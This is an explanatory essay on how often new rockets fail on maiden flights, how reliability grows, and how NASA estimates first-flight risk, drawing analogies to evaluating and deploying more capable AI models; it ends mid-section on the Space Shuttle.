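# What first-flight failures of rockets imply for first deployments of more capable AI

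## First flights, reliability growth and the question for AI

New rocket designs fail far more often on their maiden flights, or first launch attempts, than on later flights, even though engineers have already tested the parts and have often flown earlier rockets. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in a partly similar position, because they test a new model in the laboratory and compare it with weaker models already in use before releasing it. The public record of rocket launches, which goes back to the 1950s, gives some idea of how well tests and experience with a weaker system predict what a stronger one will do. People who write about AI disagree about how much of this record applies to AI.

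### From ignition to orbit

A launch vehicle is a rocket that carries a payload, usually one or more satellites, into space. Gaining height is a smaller part of the job than gaining speed, because a satellite needs to travel at roughly 28,000 kilometres per hour to stay in orbit. NASA's *Chapter 14* defines a launch as the period of powered flight in which the vehicle climbs above the atmosphere and accelerates to at least that speed. The launch ends when the last stage burns out and the spacecraft separates. Even an efficient rocket is about 85 per cent fuel by mass, which leaves engineers little weight for thicker walls or spare equipment.

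Most launch vehicles have two or three stages, each with its own engines and propellant tanks. The first stage's engines ignite on the pad, and the vehicle rises once their thrust exceeds its weight. When that stage has burned its propellant, it drops away and the next one ignites in very thin air. The fairing, a shell that protects the payload during ascent, splits and falls off. Throughout the flight, a guidance system of sensors and computers keeps the vehicle balanced and steers it. At the right altitude and speed, as National Geographic's *Rockets 101* explains, the upper engine cuts off, and the vehicle can release its payload.

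One failed step can make a whole flight fail. NASA reports that it lost the OCO-1 spacecraft in February 2009 when the fairing of its Taurus XL rocket failed to separate. On the sixth launch of Alpha, a small rocket from the American company Firefly, the upper engine lost its nozzle extension during stage separation. According to Flying, the rocket then fell short of orbital speed.

### What counts as a failed launch

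US government launch buyers measure success from the final liftoff command to the delivery of each payload into its specified orbit, according to a definition quoted in *Launch Vehicle Reliability and Risk Metrics* (Guarro, 2018). Public launch lists use similar criteria. The Space Devs, who maintain one such list, count a launch as a failure if the vehicle did not reach orbit or the payload did not separate. A partial failure usually means that the vehicle reached orbit but left its payload in the wrong one.

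Most of the difficulty in counting comes from that middle category. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, in *General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects*, calls a simple pass or fail "rather a blunt instrument" and scores launches between 0 and 1. For a single payload, a usable but incorrect orbit earns 0.75, an unusable orbit 0.40, and no orbit 0. He treats any score below 0.75 as a failure, though he concedes that one could argue for a somewhat lower threshold. The second flight of Europe's Ariane 5, in 1997, scores exactly 0.75 on his scale, while NASA's introductory text simply lists it as a success. Standards have also changed. In the 1950s, a US government rocket that rose a few metres might still count as a partial success because the ignition had worked.

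Regulators use yet another definition of failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States, and its concern is the safety of the public below. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft guide for launch companies, counts a flight as a failure if it drops debris outside the planned area, even if it delivers its satellite, but not if the satellite reaches the right orbit and then doesn't work. Any failure rate therefore depends on the definition used, especially for new rockets, whose troubled flights often partly succeed.

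### Testing on the ground

Engineers first test a launch vehicle's components, such as valves and circuit boards, and then its complete engines. Next they run the engines of a whole stage while holding it to the ground, which they call a static fire. They then test the assembled vehicle and finally fly it. Each level of testing can expose faults that the previous one cannot, because parts that work alone may interfere with each other once connected.

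Before the Space Shuttle's first mission, NASA ran 575 tests of single main engines and 18 tests on a rig that joined three engines to a flight-weight copy of the Shuttle's tail and a flight-like fuel tank. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues report in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach* that the rig exposed at least four significant failures that could have led to the loss of the mission, the vehicle or the crew.

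Reproducing the flight itself is harder. Engineers can fuel a stage, tie it down and fire it, but they probably cannot fire it inside a chamber whose temperature and pressure change as they would during the ascent (White and Tilney, 2016, *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide*). Smaller differences between test and flight also add up. A spacecraft's standard noise test lasts 60 seconds at a constant level, whereas in flight the noise varies and shocks from each separation interrupt it. Pumping the air out of a test chamber may take eight hours, but during a launch the pressure falls in minutes.

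Ordinary test practice, as well as physics, limits what ground tests can reveal. Engineers like to vary one condition at a time so they can identify causes, but in flight many conditions change together and in a particular order. White and Tilney's worst example is a programme that ran its test scripts in alphabetical order. They also list spacecraft and launch vehicles that met their requirements on the ground and that engineers judged fit to fly, but that failed after liftoff. More realistic rehearsals help. In 50 tests held after routine checks of requirements had finished, ground controllers operated complete spacecraft as they would in a real mission. They found an average of 3.6 flaws per test serious enough to curtail the mission.

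A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which engineers intend it to work, such as the speeds, loads and temperatures a rocket must withstand. One cautious rule, which Aerospace & Defense Technology (2022) calls "fly-as-you-test", is to keep an engine in flight within limits that ground tests have already covered, and to allow extra margin for conditions that no test can imitate. Test pilots can also explore an aircraft's envelope gradually, flying a little faster or higher each time, but a rocket can't build up to orbit this way within a flight. If its first orbital flight goes well, it passes through nearly the whole envelope in minutes.

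### How reliability grows

Reliability growth is the fall in a design's failure rate as tests and flights reveal faults and engineers fix them. The US Department of Defense calls the procedure "test, analyze and fix". Engineers run the system until something fails, trace the cause, change the design, and test again to check that the fault is gone and the repair hasn't introduced a new one. A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the method in 2015. It observed that the largest gains tend to come early, because the faults most likely to cause a failure are also most likely to turn up first.

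Suppose a rocket's design contains four independent faults, and engineers completely remove each one the first time it causes a failure.

| Fault | Chance of causing a failure on each flight | Average number of flights until it appears | Rocket's failure rate after removal of this fault and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3 | 14% |
| B | 10% | 10 | 4% |
| C | 3% | 33 | 1% |
| D | 1% | 100 | 0% |

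The maiden flight fails about 40 per cent of the time. When it does, fault A is among the causes in roughly three cases out of four, and removing A cuts the failure rate by 26 percentage points. Then removing B cuts it by about another 10 points, and removing C by only 3. There is an 82 per cent chance that fault D will not have appeared after 20 flights, so it will probably stay undiscovered for a long time.

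Engineers often fit a smooth curve to this kind of progress. In the most common version, the failure rate after a cumulative test time T is λ(T) = μβT^(β−1), where μ sets the scale and β the speed of improvement. The system is improving if β is below 1. If β is 0.5, for instance, quadrupling the test time halves the failure rate. The National Academies panel accepted such curves for planning tests and, with checks on their assumptions, for tracking progress. It did not support using them to predict future reliability without thorough validation, which it expected would usually show that the predictions fail beyond the very near future.

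Real programmes are messier than the table. A failure early in a flight gives no evidence about what would have come later, so the FAA has companies record neither a success nor a failure for stages that never had a chance to run. After a rocket has exploded on its first three flights, its upper stage may still be untested in flight. Repairs can also go wrong. During development of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, a realistic test exposed a hardware problem, and engineers changed the design but did not repeat the test. The first problem had hidden a second one in the logic that shut down the descent engines, and the lander crashed on Mars.

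Reliability grows only for the conditions in which people have used the system, and this is the limit that matters most for comparing weaker and stronger systems. The National Academies panel gives the example of a machine that engineers test in the cold, repair, and then test in the heat, where its reliability may drop even though it now has fewer faults. Adding functions can have the same effect. Suppose engineers have removed faults A, B and C from the invented rocket, and then fit a more powerful engine that shakes it harder. If the extra vibration raises fault D's chance of causing a failure from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, the rocket will start to fail on about one flight in five, despite its excellent record.

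Still, experience matters a great deal. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), a non-profit that advises the US government on launches, bases its forecasts on more than 800 American and European missions and finds that reliability growth is one of the most significant factors in them. Guarro's analysis of launch failures since 1981 found that every cause investigators could establish was an error in design or production, and it found no evidence of a sound part breaking at random. This suggests why experience helps, since engineers can correct such errors once they find them but could do much less about random failures.

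### The question for AI

The AI models discussed here are programs that developers train on large amounts of data. They can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. A model's first deployment is its first use on real tasks, whether inside the company that made it or by the public. Its operating envelope is the range of tasks people give it and tools it can use. People tend to give a more capable model longer tasks and more access because it can handle them, which widens the envelope. Tests that a developer designed for weaker models may then fail to cover all the conditions in which the new one works. The question is how much the developer can know before first deployment about what the model will do.

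Evidence about a new system's reliability comes from tests of its parts, the record of weaker systems, and early use of the new system itself. Launch regulators have had to decide how much weight to give each. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the FAA requires an estimate of the probability of failure that accounts for the flights of other vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once the vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must include its own results. A company may also use calculations based on the vehicle's parts, but only if it shows that they agree with the flight record.

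There are good reasons for that last condition. Guarro counts 37 failures in 597 missions, or about one in 16, while estimates built from handbook failure rates for components typically predicted between one in 200 and one in 2,000. The handbooks drew on cars and other machines on the ground, and the calculations assumed a design free of errors. Cross and Vesely point out in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that early flights also fail more often than such calculations predict, because the calculations usually describe a mature vehicle. An AI model can't be divided into parts like valves and pumps. The nearest equivalents are tests of a single ability, or of a safety filter on its own, and the same worry applies to them because each piece may pass while the combination fails.

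Using the record of weaker systems requires deciding which of them are similar enough to count. The FAA suggests weighting each past vehicle from 0, if it bears no resemblance to the new one, to 1, if it is equivalent. It regards the step from SpaceX's Falcon 1 to the much larger Falcon 9 as big enough to reduce or cancel the value of the earlier flights. The same can hold for a vehicle whose stages and guidance system have all flown before, but never together. Companies that fly early and fix problems afterwards also lose more of their first rockets than those that try to remove weaknesses beforehand. For AI, the record consists of what earlier models could do and how they misbehaved, and there is no agreed scale for how closely one model resembles the next.

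Early use gives the most direct evidence of reliability, but with rockets this evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose similar vehicles failed on 3 of 10 early flights. A standard statistical starting point, which the FAA uses in its own examples, adds half a failure and half a success to the count, giving an estimated failure rate of 3.5 in 11, or 32 per cent. If the new rocket's first flight succeeds and is weighted the same as the others, the estimate falls only to 29 per cent. An AI model may handle more tasks in its first hour than a rocket family flies in its history, so a fault that appears once in a hundred uses should appear almost immediately. Rare faults, and faults that nobody recognises, could take much longer to find. The developer also has to put the model to use to get this evidence, which is a bad way to learn about faults if, as some writers on AI argue, the first serious failure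 could rule out another attempt.

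## How often new rockets fail on their first flights

Published failure rates for first flights range from about one in ten to about one in two. Analysts mostly agree on what happened to particular rockets, but they differ over which rockets count as new and which companies to include in the sample.

### New rockets since 2010

The German company Isar Aerospace launched its Spectrum rocket for the first time on 30 March 2025, from Andøya in Arctic Norway. After about 21 seconds the first stage seemed to steer too hard. The automatic safety system shut down the engines, and the rocket fell into the sea and exploded. Isar's chief executive called the launch "a great success" because the engines had lit and the rocket had flown for 30 seconds. Seradata, which runs a database of space launches, counted it as a failure in *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025), but did not find the failure surprising.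 By its count, 18 of the 40 new rockets since 2010 had failed on their maiden flights.

| Flight | Failures among all new rockets since 2010 | Failures among the 12 rockets with five recorded flights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 (45%) | 4 of 12 |
| Second | 7 of 26 (27%) | 1 of 12 |
| Third | 1 of 18 (6%) | 0 of 12 |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0 of 12 |

Seradata's figure comes from a small sample of 40 first flights, 18 of which failed. If every new rocket had the same underlying chance of failing its first flight, the standard 95 per cent interval for that chance would be about 31 to 60 per cent.

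The failure rate depends slightly on how the flights are counted. Seradata gives a total of 40 rockets but names only 39, of which 18 failed, or 46 per cent. It also counts the first flight of Europe's Ariane 6 as a failure, although the rocket released satellites in orbit before its upper stage failed to restart for a final burn. Counting that flight as a success would give 17 failures in 40, or 42.5 per cent. The list also omits a few vehicles that first flew in those years, including China's Kinetica-1 and SpaceX's Starship.

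Rockets in general fail far less often than new rockets do on their first flights. From January 2025 to 5 December 2026, 21 of 616 attempts to reach orbit failed, or about 3 per cent. SpaceX's Falcon rockets made 295 of those launches without a failure, which lowers the overall rate. All other rockets together failed between 6 and 7 per cent of the time, and a new rocket is still roughly seven times as likely as that to fail on its first flight.

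### Do most new rockets fail?

After SpaceX lost its first rocket, Falcon 1, on its maiden flight in 2006, many observers said that new rockets usually blow up. Day (2006), in *Our rockets always blow up*, checked the first orbital attempts of 48 rocket families, going back to the one that launched Sputnik. He found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures, and concluded that most new rockets do not fail the first time. If the partial successes count as failures, he was right by a narrow margin of 25 to 23.

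A week later, Hill (2006) replied in *First flight success isn't the whole story* that more than a third of Day's successful rockets had been developed from missiles or earlier launchers. Engineers call this heritage, meaning parts, software or experience that a team carries over from an earlier system that worked. For example, the Atlas B launcher succeeded on its first flight, but it was an improved version of the Atlas A missile, which took three tries to fly successfully. Falcon 1 was a new rocket from a new company, so Hill thought it unfair to judge it against Atlas B's success.

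Hill marked nine of the 25 successes on Day's list as clearly derived from earlier rockets. Without them, the list would have 16 successes and 21 failures. But Hill did not check the failures in the same way, and some of those rockets were derived from earlier ones too. Thor Able, for example, used the Thor missile as its first stage. A fair test would remove derived rockets from both groups, and it isn't obvious whether successes or failures would then be more common.

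*First flight facts*, a later article in The Space Review, objected to Day's use of the earliest launches, because almost nobody in the 1950s knew how to build a space rocket and engineers have presumably learned more since. It counted only rockets that first flew between January 1980 and March 2002 and were not derived directly from an existing rocket. Of the 29 maiden flights that met these criteria, 14 failed, or 48 per cent. A mission counted as a failure even if the satellite arrived in working order but in a poor orbit. Across all launches since 1980, about half of the failed missions had reached some kind of orbit.

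The failure rate for first flights is between 44 and 48 per cent in all three lists, which cover different periods and use different rules. The agreement is partly luck, because the intervals are wide, and some rockets appear on more than one list. Even so, "about half" seems a reasonable summary for designs that are new in most respects, if the sample includes companies of every kind.

### Experienced companies and modified rockets

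The Space Review found that experienced companies lost 33 per cent of their new rockets on the first flight, while novices lost 73 per cent. There were 14 failures in 29 flights, so those percentages correspond to 6 failures in 18 flights for experienced companies and 8 in 11 for novices. If experience made no difference, novices would do at least this much worse by chance about one time in twenty. For such a small sample, that is decent evidence that experience matters, but not proof.

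Second flights went little better. The experienced companies failed on 38 per cent of theirs, slightly more than on their first, and the novices on 57 per cent. According to the article, a novice has nearly a 100 per cent chance of at least one failure in its first two launches, but the failure rates for those launches imply 88 per cent if the flights are independent. For new rockets as a whole, the failure rate stayed at least twice the general average of 6 per cent for the first eight launches.

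Rocket size may also matter. In The Aerospace Corporation's records, 4 of 11 small rockets failed on their first flights. Medium-sized rockets have been the most reliable, and the organisation makes separate forecasts for small, medium and heavy ones. But new companies often begin with a small rocket, so inexperience probably explains some of the apparent effect of size.

Cross and Vesely, writing for NASA, found a much lower rate: 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of American rockets from 1980 to 2017, or about one in ten. Their 90 per cent range for the average runs from one in 16 to one in seven. They combined first and second flights because the failure histories looked similar and the larger sample gave a more precise estimate. Combining Seradata's first two flights for a fair comparison gives 25 failures in 66, or 38 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 27 to 50 per cent.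 That is still nearly four times the NASA rate, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

Two of Cross and Vesely's rules account for much of their low failure rate. They included a rocket only if its developer had already made at least five successful launches, which excludes Falcon 1 and the original Falcon 9. They also treated a significantly modified rocket as new, such as one with a different upper stage or set of strap-on boosters, so their list contains nine versions of the Atlas 5 and nine of the Delta 4. Each version has its own first flight, even if most of its hardware had already flown many times.

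The modified versions probably explain more of the gap than the experience rule does. The Space Review also calculated a failure rate for experienced companies, but it counted only truly new rockets, and the rate fell only from 48 to 33 per cent. The remaining difference from Cross and Vesely's 10 per cent most likely comes from their inclusion of modified Atlases and Deltas. The comparison is rough because The Space Review counted rockets worldwide, while Cross and Vesely counted only American ones, over a different period. Still, a modified rocket from an established company seems to be several times less likely to fail than a new design from a similar company.

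### Rockets that never flew again

In Seradata's table, 45 per cent of first flights failed, compared with 6 per cent of third flights. Rockets did improve between flights, but some of the difference arises because the worst rockets drop out before their third flight.

Failure rates can fall from one flight to the next, as if companies were learning, even when no rocket improves, because less reliable rockets are more likely to drop out. Suppose ten rockets each have a 20 per cent chance of failing on every flight, another ten have a 70 per cent chance, and each company abandons its rocket after one failure. On average, nine of the 20 rockets fail on the first flight, or 45 per cent. The remaining 11 include eight of the more reliable rockets and only three of the less reliable ones, so the failure rate drops to 34 per cent on the second flight and 26 per cent on the third.

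Some companies abandon a rocket after its first flight fails. ABL's RS1 and Relativity's Terran 1 both failed on their first flights in 2023, and both companies retired them within the year. In 2006 The Space Review reported that the failure rate among novices fell to 33 per cent by the third launch. It attributed the fall as much to companies disappearing after their second failure as to companies learning from their mistakes.

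The 12 rockets with five recorded flights in Seradata's table failed on 7 of 60 flights, or 12 per cent. That figure is far too low to use as a forecast of the failure rate on maiden flights. About two in five of the rockets that succeeded on their first flight have five flights in the table, compared with about one in five of those that failed. But a short record doesn't always mean that a rocket was abandoned. Seradata published its table the day after Spectrum's first flight, and Spectrum reached orbit on its second attempt in September 2026. The table lists only two flights for China's Long March 5, which flew four times in 2025 alone.

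The same 12 rockets, followed over time, show signs of real learning. They failed on 4 of their 12 first flights and on only 3 of their next 48, and no company dropped out between flights, so dropouts cannot explain the fall. Firefly's Alpha accounts for three of the seven failures, and the other 11 rockets had only one failure between them after their first flights. These 12 may also have been easier to fix than the rockets that disappeared, so their improvement is a poor guide to what the others would have achieved.

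### Have first flights become safer?

After three successful debuts, Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (October 2013) suggested that maiden flights were becoming more reliable. It acknowledged that two of the three rockets would be expected to do better, because Falcon 9 v1.1 was a modified rocket and Kuaizhou was probably derived from a missile. But its table of new rockets seemed to support the idea. Half of the 22 rockets introduced since 1990 had failed on their maiden flights, compared with only 3 of the 10 introduced since 2000.

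Ten flights are weak evidence of a trend. Three failures in ten are consistent with an underlying failure rate of about 11 to 60 per cent. New rockets in the 1990s failed on 8 of 12 first flights, and chance alone would produce an improvement at least as large as the drop to 3 in 10 about one time in ten.

Later flights provide a better test, because Seradata could not have known their results when it made the suggestion. Four of the 40 rockets in its 2025 table had already flown by October 2013, all successfully. Eighteen of the other 36 failed on their first flights, the same 50 per cent rate that Seradata had given for the whole period since 1990.

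Another 12 new designs flew for the first time between April 2025 and 5 December 2026.

| First flight | Rocket | Country | Had the developer reached orbit before? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2025 | Eris | Australia | No | Failure |
| 3 December 2025 | Zhuque-3 | China | Yes | Success |
| 23 December 2025 | HANBIT-Nano | South Korea | No | Failure |
| 23 December 2025 | Long March 12A | China | Yes | Success |
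| 17 January 2026 | Ceres-2 | China | Yes | Failure |
| 30 March 2026 | Kinetica 2 | China | Yes | Success |
| 3 April 2026 | Tianlong-3 | China | Yes | Failure |
| 30 April 2026 | Soyuz-5 | Russia | Yes | Success |
| 1 June 2026 | Long March 12B | China | Yes | Success |
| 10 July 2026 | Long March 10B | China | Yes | Success |
| 18 July 2026 | Vikram-1 | India | No | Success |
| 1 September 2026 | Pallas-1 | China | Yes | Success |

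All four failures happened during ascent. Eris had barely cleared its pad when one of its four first-stage engines appeared to shut down, followed by another, according to Seradata's *Gilmour Space's Eris rocket succumbs to the curse of maiden flights* (2025). Ceres-2 also had a first-stage failure, as Next Spaceflight records. Caixin's *Space Pioneer's Falcon 9 Rival Fails on Maiden Flight* (2026) attributes the loss of Tianlong-3 only to an anomaly in flight. During a static test in 2024, Tianlong-3's first stage had broken free and climbed several kilometres, according to *First Tianlong-3 launch fails* (2026). The table counts a flight as a success if it reached orbit. Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A did so, but both lost their reusable first stages during landing attempts.

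Four failures in 12 is a third, which is lower than the earlier rate, but the interval is wide, at about 14 to 61 per cent. Adding these flights to Seradata's 40 gives 22 failures in 52, or 42 per cent, with an interval of 30 to 56 per cent. Among the rockets that flew after Seradata's optimistic article of 2013, 22 of 48 failed, or 46 per cent. The failure rate may have improved somewhat, but the record doesn't show it yet.

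The arrival of so many new companies could be one reason the overall failure rate has stayed where it was. In Seradata's 2025 table, the first orbital rockets of six American startups (Astra, Rocket Lab, Firefly, Virgin Orbit, ABL and Relativity) all failed on their maiden flights. Over the same period, five new Long March rockets from China's long-established state industry all succeeded. Since April 2025, newcomers have failed on 2 of 3 first flights, and developers that had reached orbit before have failed on 2 of 9. Established developers could therefore have improved without lowering the overall rate, because newcomers made up more of the total. Experience doesn't guarantee success, though. Ceres-2 came from a company that had launched its smaller Ceres-1 many times, and Vikram-1 was its maker's first orbital rocket.

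Ten modified versions of existing rockets also made their first flights in these 20 months: three of Japan's H3, two each of Ariane 6 and Vulcan, and one each of Zhuque-2E, Soyuz-2 and Starship. Eight succeeded and Starship partly succeeded. The one outright failure was a new version of Vulcan on 15 November 2026 (Jewett, 2026, *ULA Vulcan Rocket Suffers Anomaly During First Amazon Leo Launch*). One or two failures in ten is close to Cross and Vesely's rate, and it comes from flights they could not have used. Deciding which rockets are new and which are modified again takes judgement. Moving Long March 12A and 12B into the modified group because of their names would raise the failure rate for new designs from 4 in 12 to 4 in 10.

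### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone calculates a failure rate. Any new rocket belongs to several at once, which complicates the calculation. Rocket Lab's Neutron, for example, is a new design much larger than the company's Electron, but Rocket Lab is no longer a novice, having launched Electron 20 times in 2026 without a failure. Neutron had still not flown by early December 2026, after Spaceflight Now's *Window for 2026 launch debut of Rocket Lab's Neutron rocket 'is narrowing'* (2026) had warned in August that its debut might slip.

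| Past flights used as the reference class | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flights of new rockets, 2010 to March 2025 | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31–60% |
| First flights of new rockets from experienced companies, 1980 to 2002 | 6 of 18 | 33% | 16–56% |
| First flights of new rockets from novices, 1980 to 2002 | 8 of 11 | 73% | 43–90% |
| First two flights of new and modified American rockets from experienced companies, 1980 to 2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% | 6–16% |

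The class of new rockets from experienced companies fits Neutron best, but it has only 18 flights, the latest from 2002. The class with 151 flights gives a much more precise estimate, but it consists mostly of modified Atlases and Deltas. This trade-off is common because narrowing a reference class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. For Neutron, a failure probability near one in three seems a sensible starting point, and a forecaster could reasonably go lower after looking closely at how Rocket Lab has tested it.

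The same choice arises with a new AI model. Leading developers have released many models, so novice rocket makers are a poor comparison for them. It is harder to say whether the model is a new design. If a developer takes a model already in use, trains it a little further and releases it for the same tasks, the result resembles an Atlas 5 with an extra booster. A much larger model trained from scratch is closer to Neutron, because the staff and methods carry over but the product is entirely new. The version number doesn't settle the question. The Space Review remarked that a different name does not make a rocket new, and an AI model can also change a great deal while keeping a familiar name.

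Rocket failure rates should not be used as estimates for AI deployments. A launch usually has one main job, while a model may handle millions of tasks, doing nearly all of them well and a few very badly. A forecaster would have to define a failed first deployment, perhaps as misbehaviour serious enough that the developer withdraws the model or restricts its use. The forecaster would also have to include models that developers withdrew soon after release, because leaving them out would repeat the mistake of judging new rockets by the 12 that reached five flights.

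Until someone has made such a count, any forecast that starts from past models will depend heavily on whether the new model is classed as a "new design" or a "new version". For rockets, that choice changes the estimated failure rate by a factor of three or more. A developer that wants its model treated as a new version should therefore be able to say what has stayed the same since the last one, and show by testing that those parts still behave as they did.

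## NASA's estimate of the risk of a first flight

A company that wants credit for the proven parts of a new rocket has to say how much those parts lower its chance of failure. Cross and Vesely developed a way to estimate this for NASA. Their failure rate of one in ten comes from 15 failures in 151 early flights. They sort those failures by the part of the rocket that failed and use the results to estimate the risk for a rocket that has never flown. Then they lower the estimate for parts with a good record on other rockets. For a hypothetical two-stage rocket, the estimated chance of failure is about 13 per cent before this reduction and 9 per cent after it.

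### What an estimate built from parts leaves out

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates a system's failure probability from the failure probabilities of its parts. Analysts list the chains of events that could destroy the vehicle, work out which parts would have to fail in each chain, give every part a failure rate, and combine the rates into a total. For instance, if a tank has two relief valves and each sticks on one flight in 1,000, analysts multiply the two rates to get a one-in-a-million chance that both stick.

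The multiplication is right only if the valves fail independently. Suppose that 5 per cent of valve failures have a cause that affects both valves, such as a bad batch of seals or a technician who fitted both the wrong way round. Both valves would then stick about once in 20,000 flights, 50 times as often as the analysts calculated. Cross and Vesely expect new rockets to contain more of these shared faults, because engineers have had little chance to test the whole system together. They also list design errors, poor quality control, installation errors and the effects of the flight environment among the causes of failure that a PRA omits or underestimates.

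Flights and repairs gradually remove such faults. Cross and Vesely estimate that the average rocket's first flight can be ten times as risky as a flight of the mature vehicle that a PRA describes. Mattenberger, Leszczynski and colleagues point out in *Launch vehicle reliability growth* (2012) that a rocket may fly so rarely that it retires before it matures. They call it "dangerously misleading" to choose between designs by their mature risk, because the buyer will mostly fly the immature version.

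Guarro's examples of over-optimistic calculations include a retired rocket with a predicted failure rate of one in 400, which failed on about one flight in 19. A loss in 1999 shows why calculations based on part failure rates miss many failures. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding describe how a Titan rocket left a Milstar communications satellite in a useless orbit after its Centaur upper stage tumbled out of control. Someone had typed a zero instead of a one for an exponent in the flight software. The people who checked the software didn't understand it well enough to notice. Engineers ran their tests with default values rather than the values that would be used in flight, and launch site staff saw something odd but did not pursue it. Every part worked, so part failure rates would not have accounted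 for this loss.

### Building the invented rocket

Cross and Vesely still estimate the risk part by part, but they take the failure rates from real first and second flights. These rates include failures caused by design errors and bad installation, as well as other causes. The hypothetical rocket has three liquid-fuelled engines and two solid-fuel motors in its first stage, and two engines in its upper stage. Each engine and motor has its own steering gear, called thrust vector control, and the rocket also has avionics, the electronics and software that guide the flight.

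| Part | Failures on first two flights | Risk for each | Number on the rocket | Combined risk | Combined risk after heritage credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 2 of 151 | 1.3% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 of 203 | 1.0% | 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Solid motors | 1 of 161 | 0.6% | 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 of 148 | 2.0% | 2 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Stage separation | 3 of 220 | 1.4% | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
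| Fairing separation | 3 of 149 | 2.0% | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Thrust vector control | 1 of 512 | 0.2% | 7 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| **Whole rocket** | | | | **13.4%** | **9.0%** |

If one engine has a failure probability p, the chance that at least one of n engines fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the two upper-stage engines, that is 1 − (1 − 0.0203)², or 4.0 per cent. The total is 1 minus the product of the chances that each group of parts works. Adding the column would give 14.2 per cent, which is too high because it counts a flight twice if two groups fail on it.

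The result, 0.134 or about one in 7.5, is higher than the one-in-ten average because this rocket has more engines than most. Three digits overstate the precision of the estimate, because every row depends on only one, two or three failures. For example, 3 failures in 148 upper-stage engines are consistent with a true rate from about 0.7 to 5.8 per cent. The method also counts every additional engine as additional risk, which overstates the risk for a rocket that can lose an engine and still reach orbit.

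### Credit for parts that have flown before

Cross and Vesely then suppose that some parts come from other rockets. The solid motors have a familiar design, and engineers have corrected the one design failure in their history. The upper-stage engine has also had one design-related failure, followed by many successes. Cross and Vesely credit the motors, the engine and their steering gear with five flights each, as if these parts had already flown five times on the new rocket.

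Credit for five flights cuts the estimated risk from each upper-stage engine by 88 per cent, from about one in 50 to one in 400, and the risk from the solid motors by 72 per cent. The reductions differ because Cross and Vesely draw a separate curve for each kind of part. Each curve levels off after five, seven or ten flights, depending on the part's history.

Four rows of the table get no credit. The first-stage engine, the fairing and the stage separation system are new designs. The avionics get none because the software will be unique to this rocket. Together these four give the rocket a 7.4 per cent chance of failure, so the proven parts could never bring the total below that, however good they were. (The figure for steering gear seems to credit three units where the text describes four. Crediting four would lower the total to 8.8 per cent.)

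NASA needs a risk estimate that moves from the early risk to the mature risk over a programme of many flights. Cross and Vesely combine the two as p = (1 − f)p₀ + f·p_ε, where p₀ is the PRA's figure, p_ε is the early-flight figure, and f is the share of early risk that remains after credit. For a new fairing, f is 1, so the PRA's figure has no effect on the estimate. For the upper-stage engine, f is 0.12. If a PRA put that engine's risk at one in 1,000, the combined estimate would be about one in 300. Even after the credit, nearly three quarters of that risk would come from the early-flight record.

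### What ten successes are worth

The estimated risk of failure should fall as a rocket keeps succeeding, and Cross and Vesely give an estimate for each of the first ten flights, assuming no failures. They publish the numbers without a formula, but a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, reproduces all of them.

Let p be the rocket's true chance of failing on any flight. A beta distribution gives each possible value of p a weight proportional to p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1), and the average of p is a/(a+b). The probability of n flights without a failure is (1−p)^n. Multiplying the weight by this probability gives p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b+n−1), which is the weight for a beta distribution with b+n in place of b. The new average is therefore a/(a+b+n).

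The first two estimates, 0.134 before any flight and 0.070 after one success, determine a and b. Dividing the first by the second gives (a+b+1)/(a+b) = 1.914, so a+b is about 1.094 and a is about 0.147. The formula then gives 0.147/3.094, or 0.048, after two successes and 0.147/11.094, or 0.013, after ten.

| Successful flights so far | Cross and Vesely's estimate for the next flight | The same starting estimate, held ten times as firmly |
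|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% (1 in 7) | 13.4% |
| 1 | 7.0% (1 in 14) | 12.3% |
| 2 | 4.8% (1 in 21) | 11.4% |
| 5 | 2.4% (1 in 41) | 9.2% |
| 10 | 1.3% (1 in 75) | 7.0% |

The sum a+b is the number of flights' worth of evidence that the starting estimate counts for. Here it is barely one, so a single success nearly halves the estimated risk. If the same 13.4 per cent estimate counted for ten times as many flights, it would take ten successes to lower it to 7 per cent. How fast the estimate falls depends on how widely rockets differ in risk. The 151 flights are much weaker evidence of this than of the average risk of a new rocket, which they establish fairly well, because they include at most two flights per rocket.

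The values of a and b also imply an odd belief about new rockets, that most are very good and a few are terrible. Before the first launch, they imply an even chance that the rocket's probability of failure is below 1 per cent, and a one-in-ten chance that it is above 50 per cent. One success makes it much less likely that the rocket is one of the terrible ones, so the estimated risk drops sharply even if the engineers have changed nothing. If the first flight fails, the formula puts the risk of the second at 55 per cent, before any allowance for repairs.

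### The Space Shuttle and Falcon 9

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger accident killed the crew of the 25th flight in January 1986. For those 24 successes, the beta formula gives a failure risk of about one in 170.

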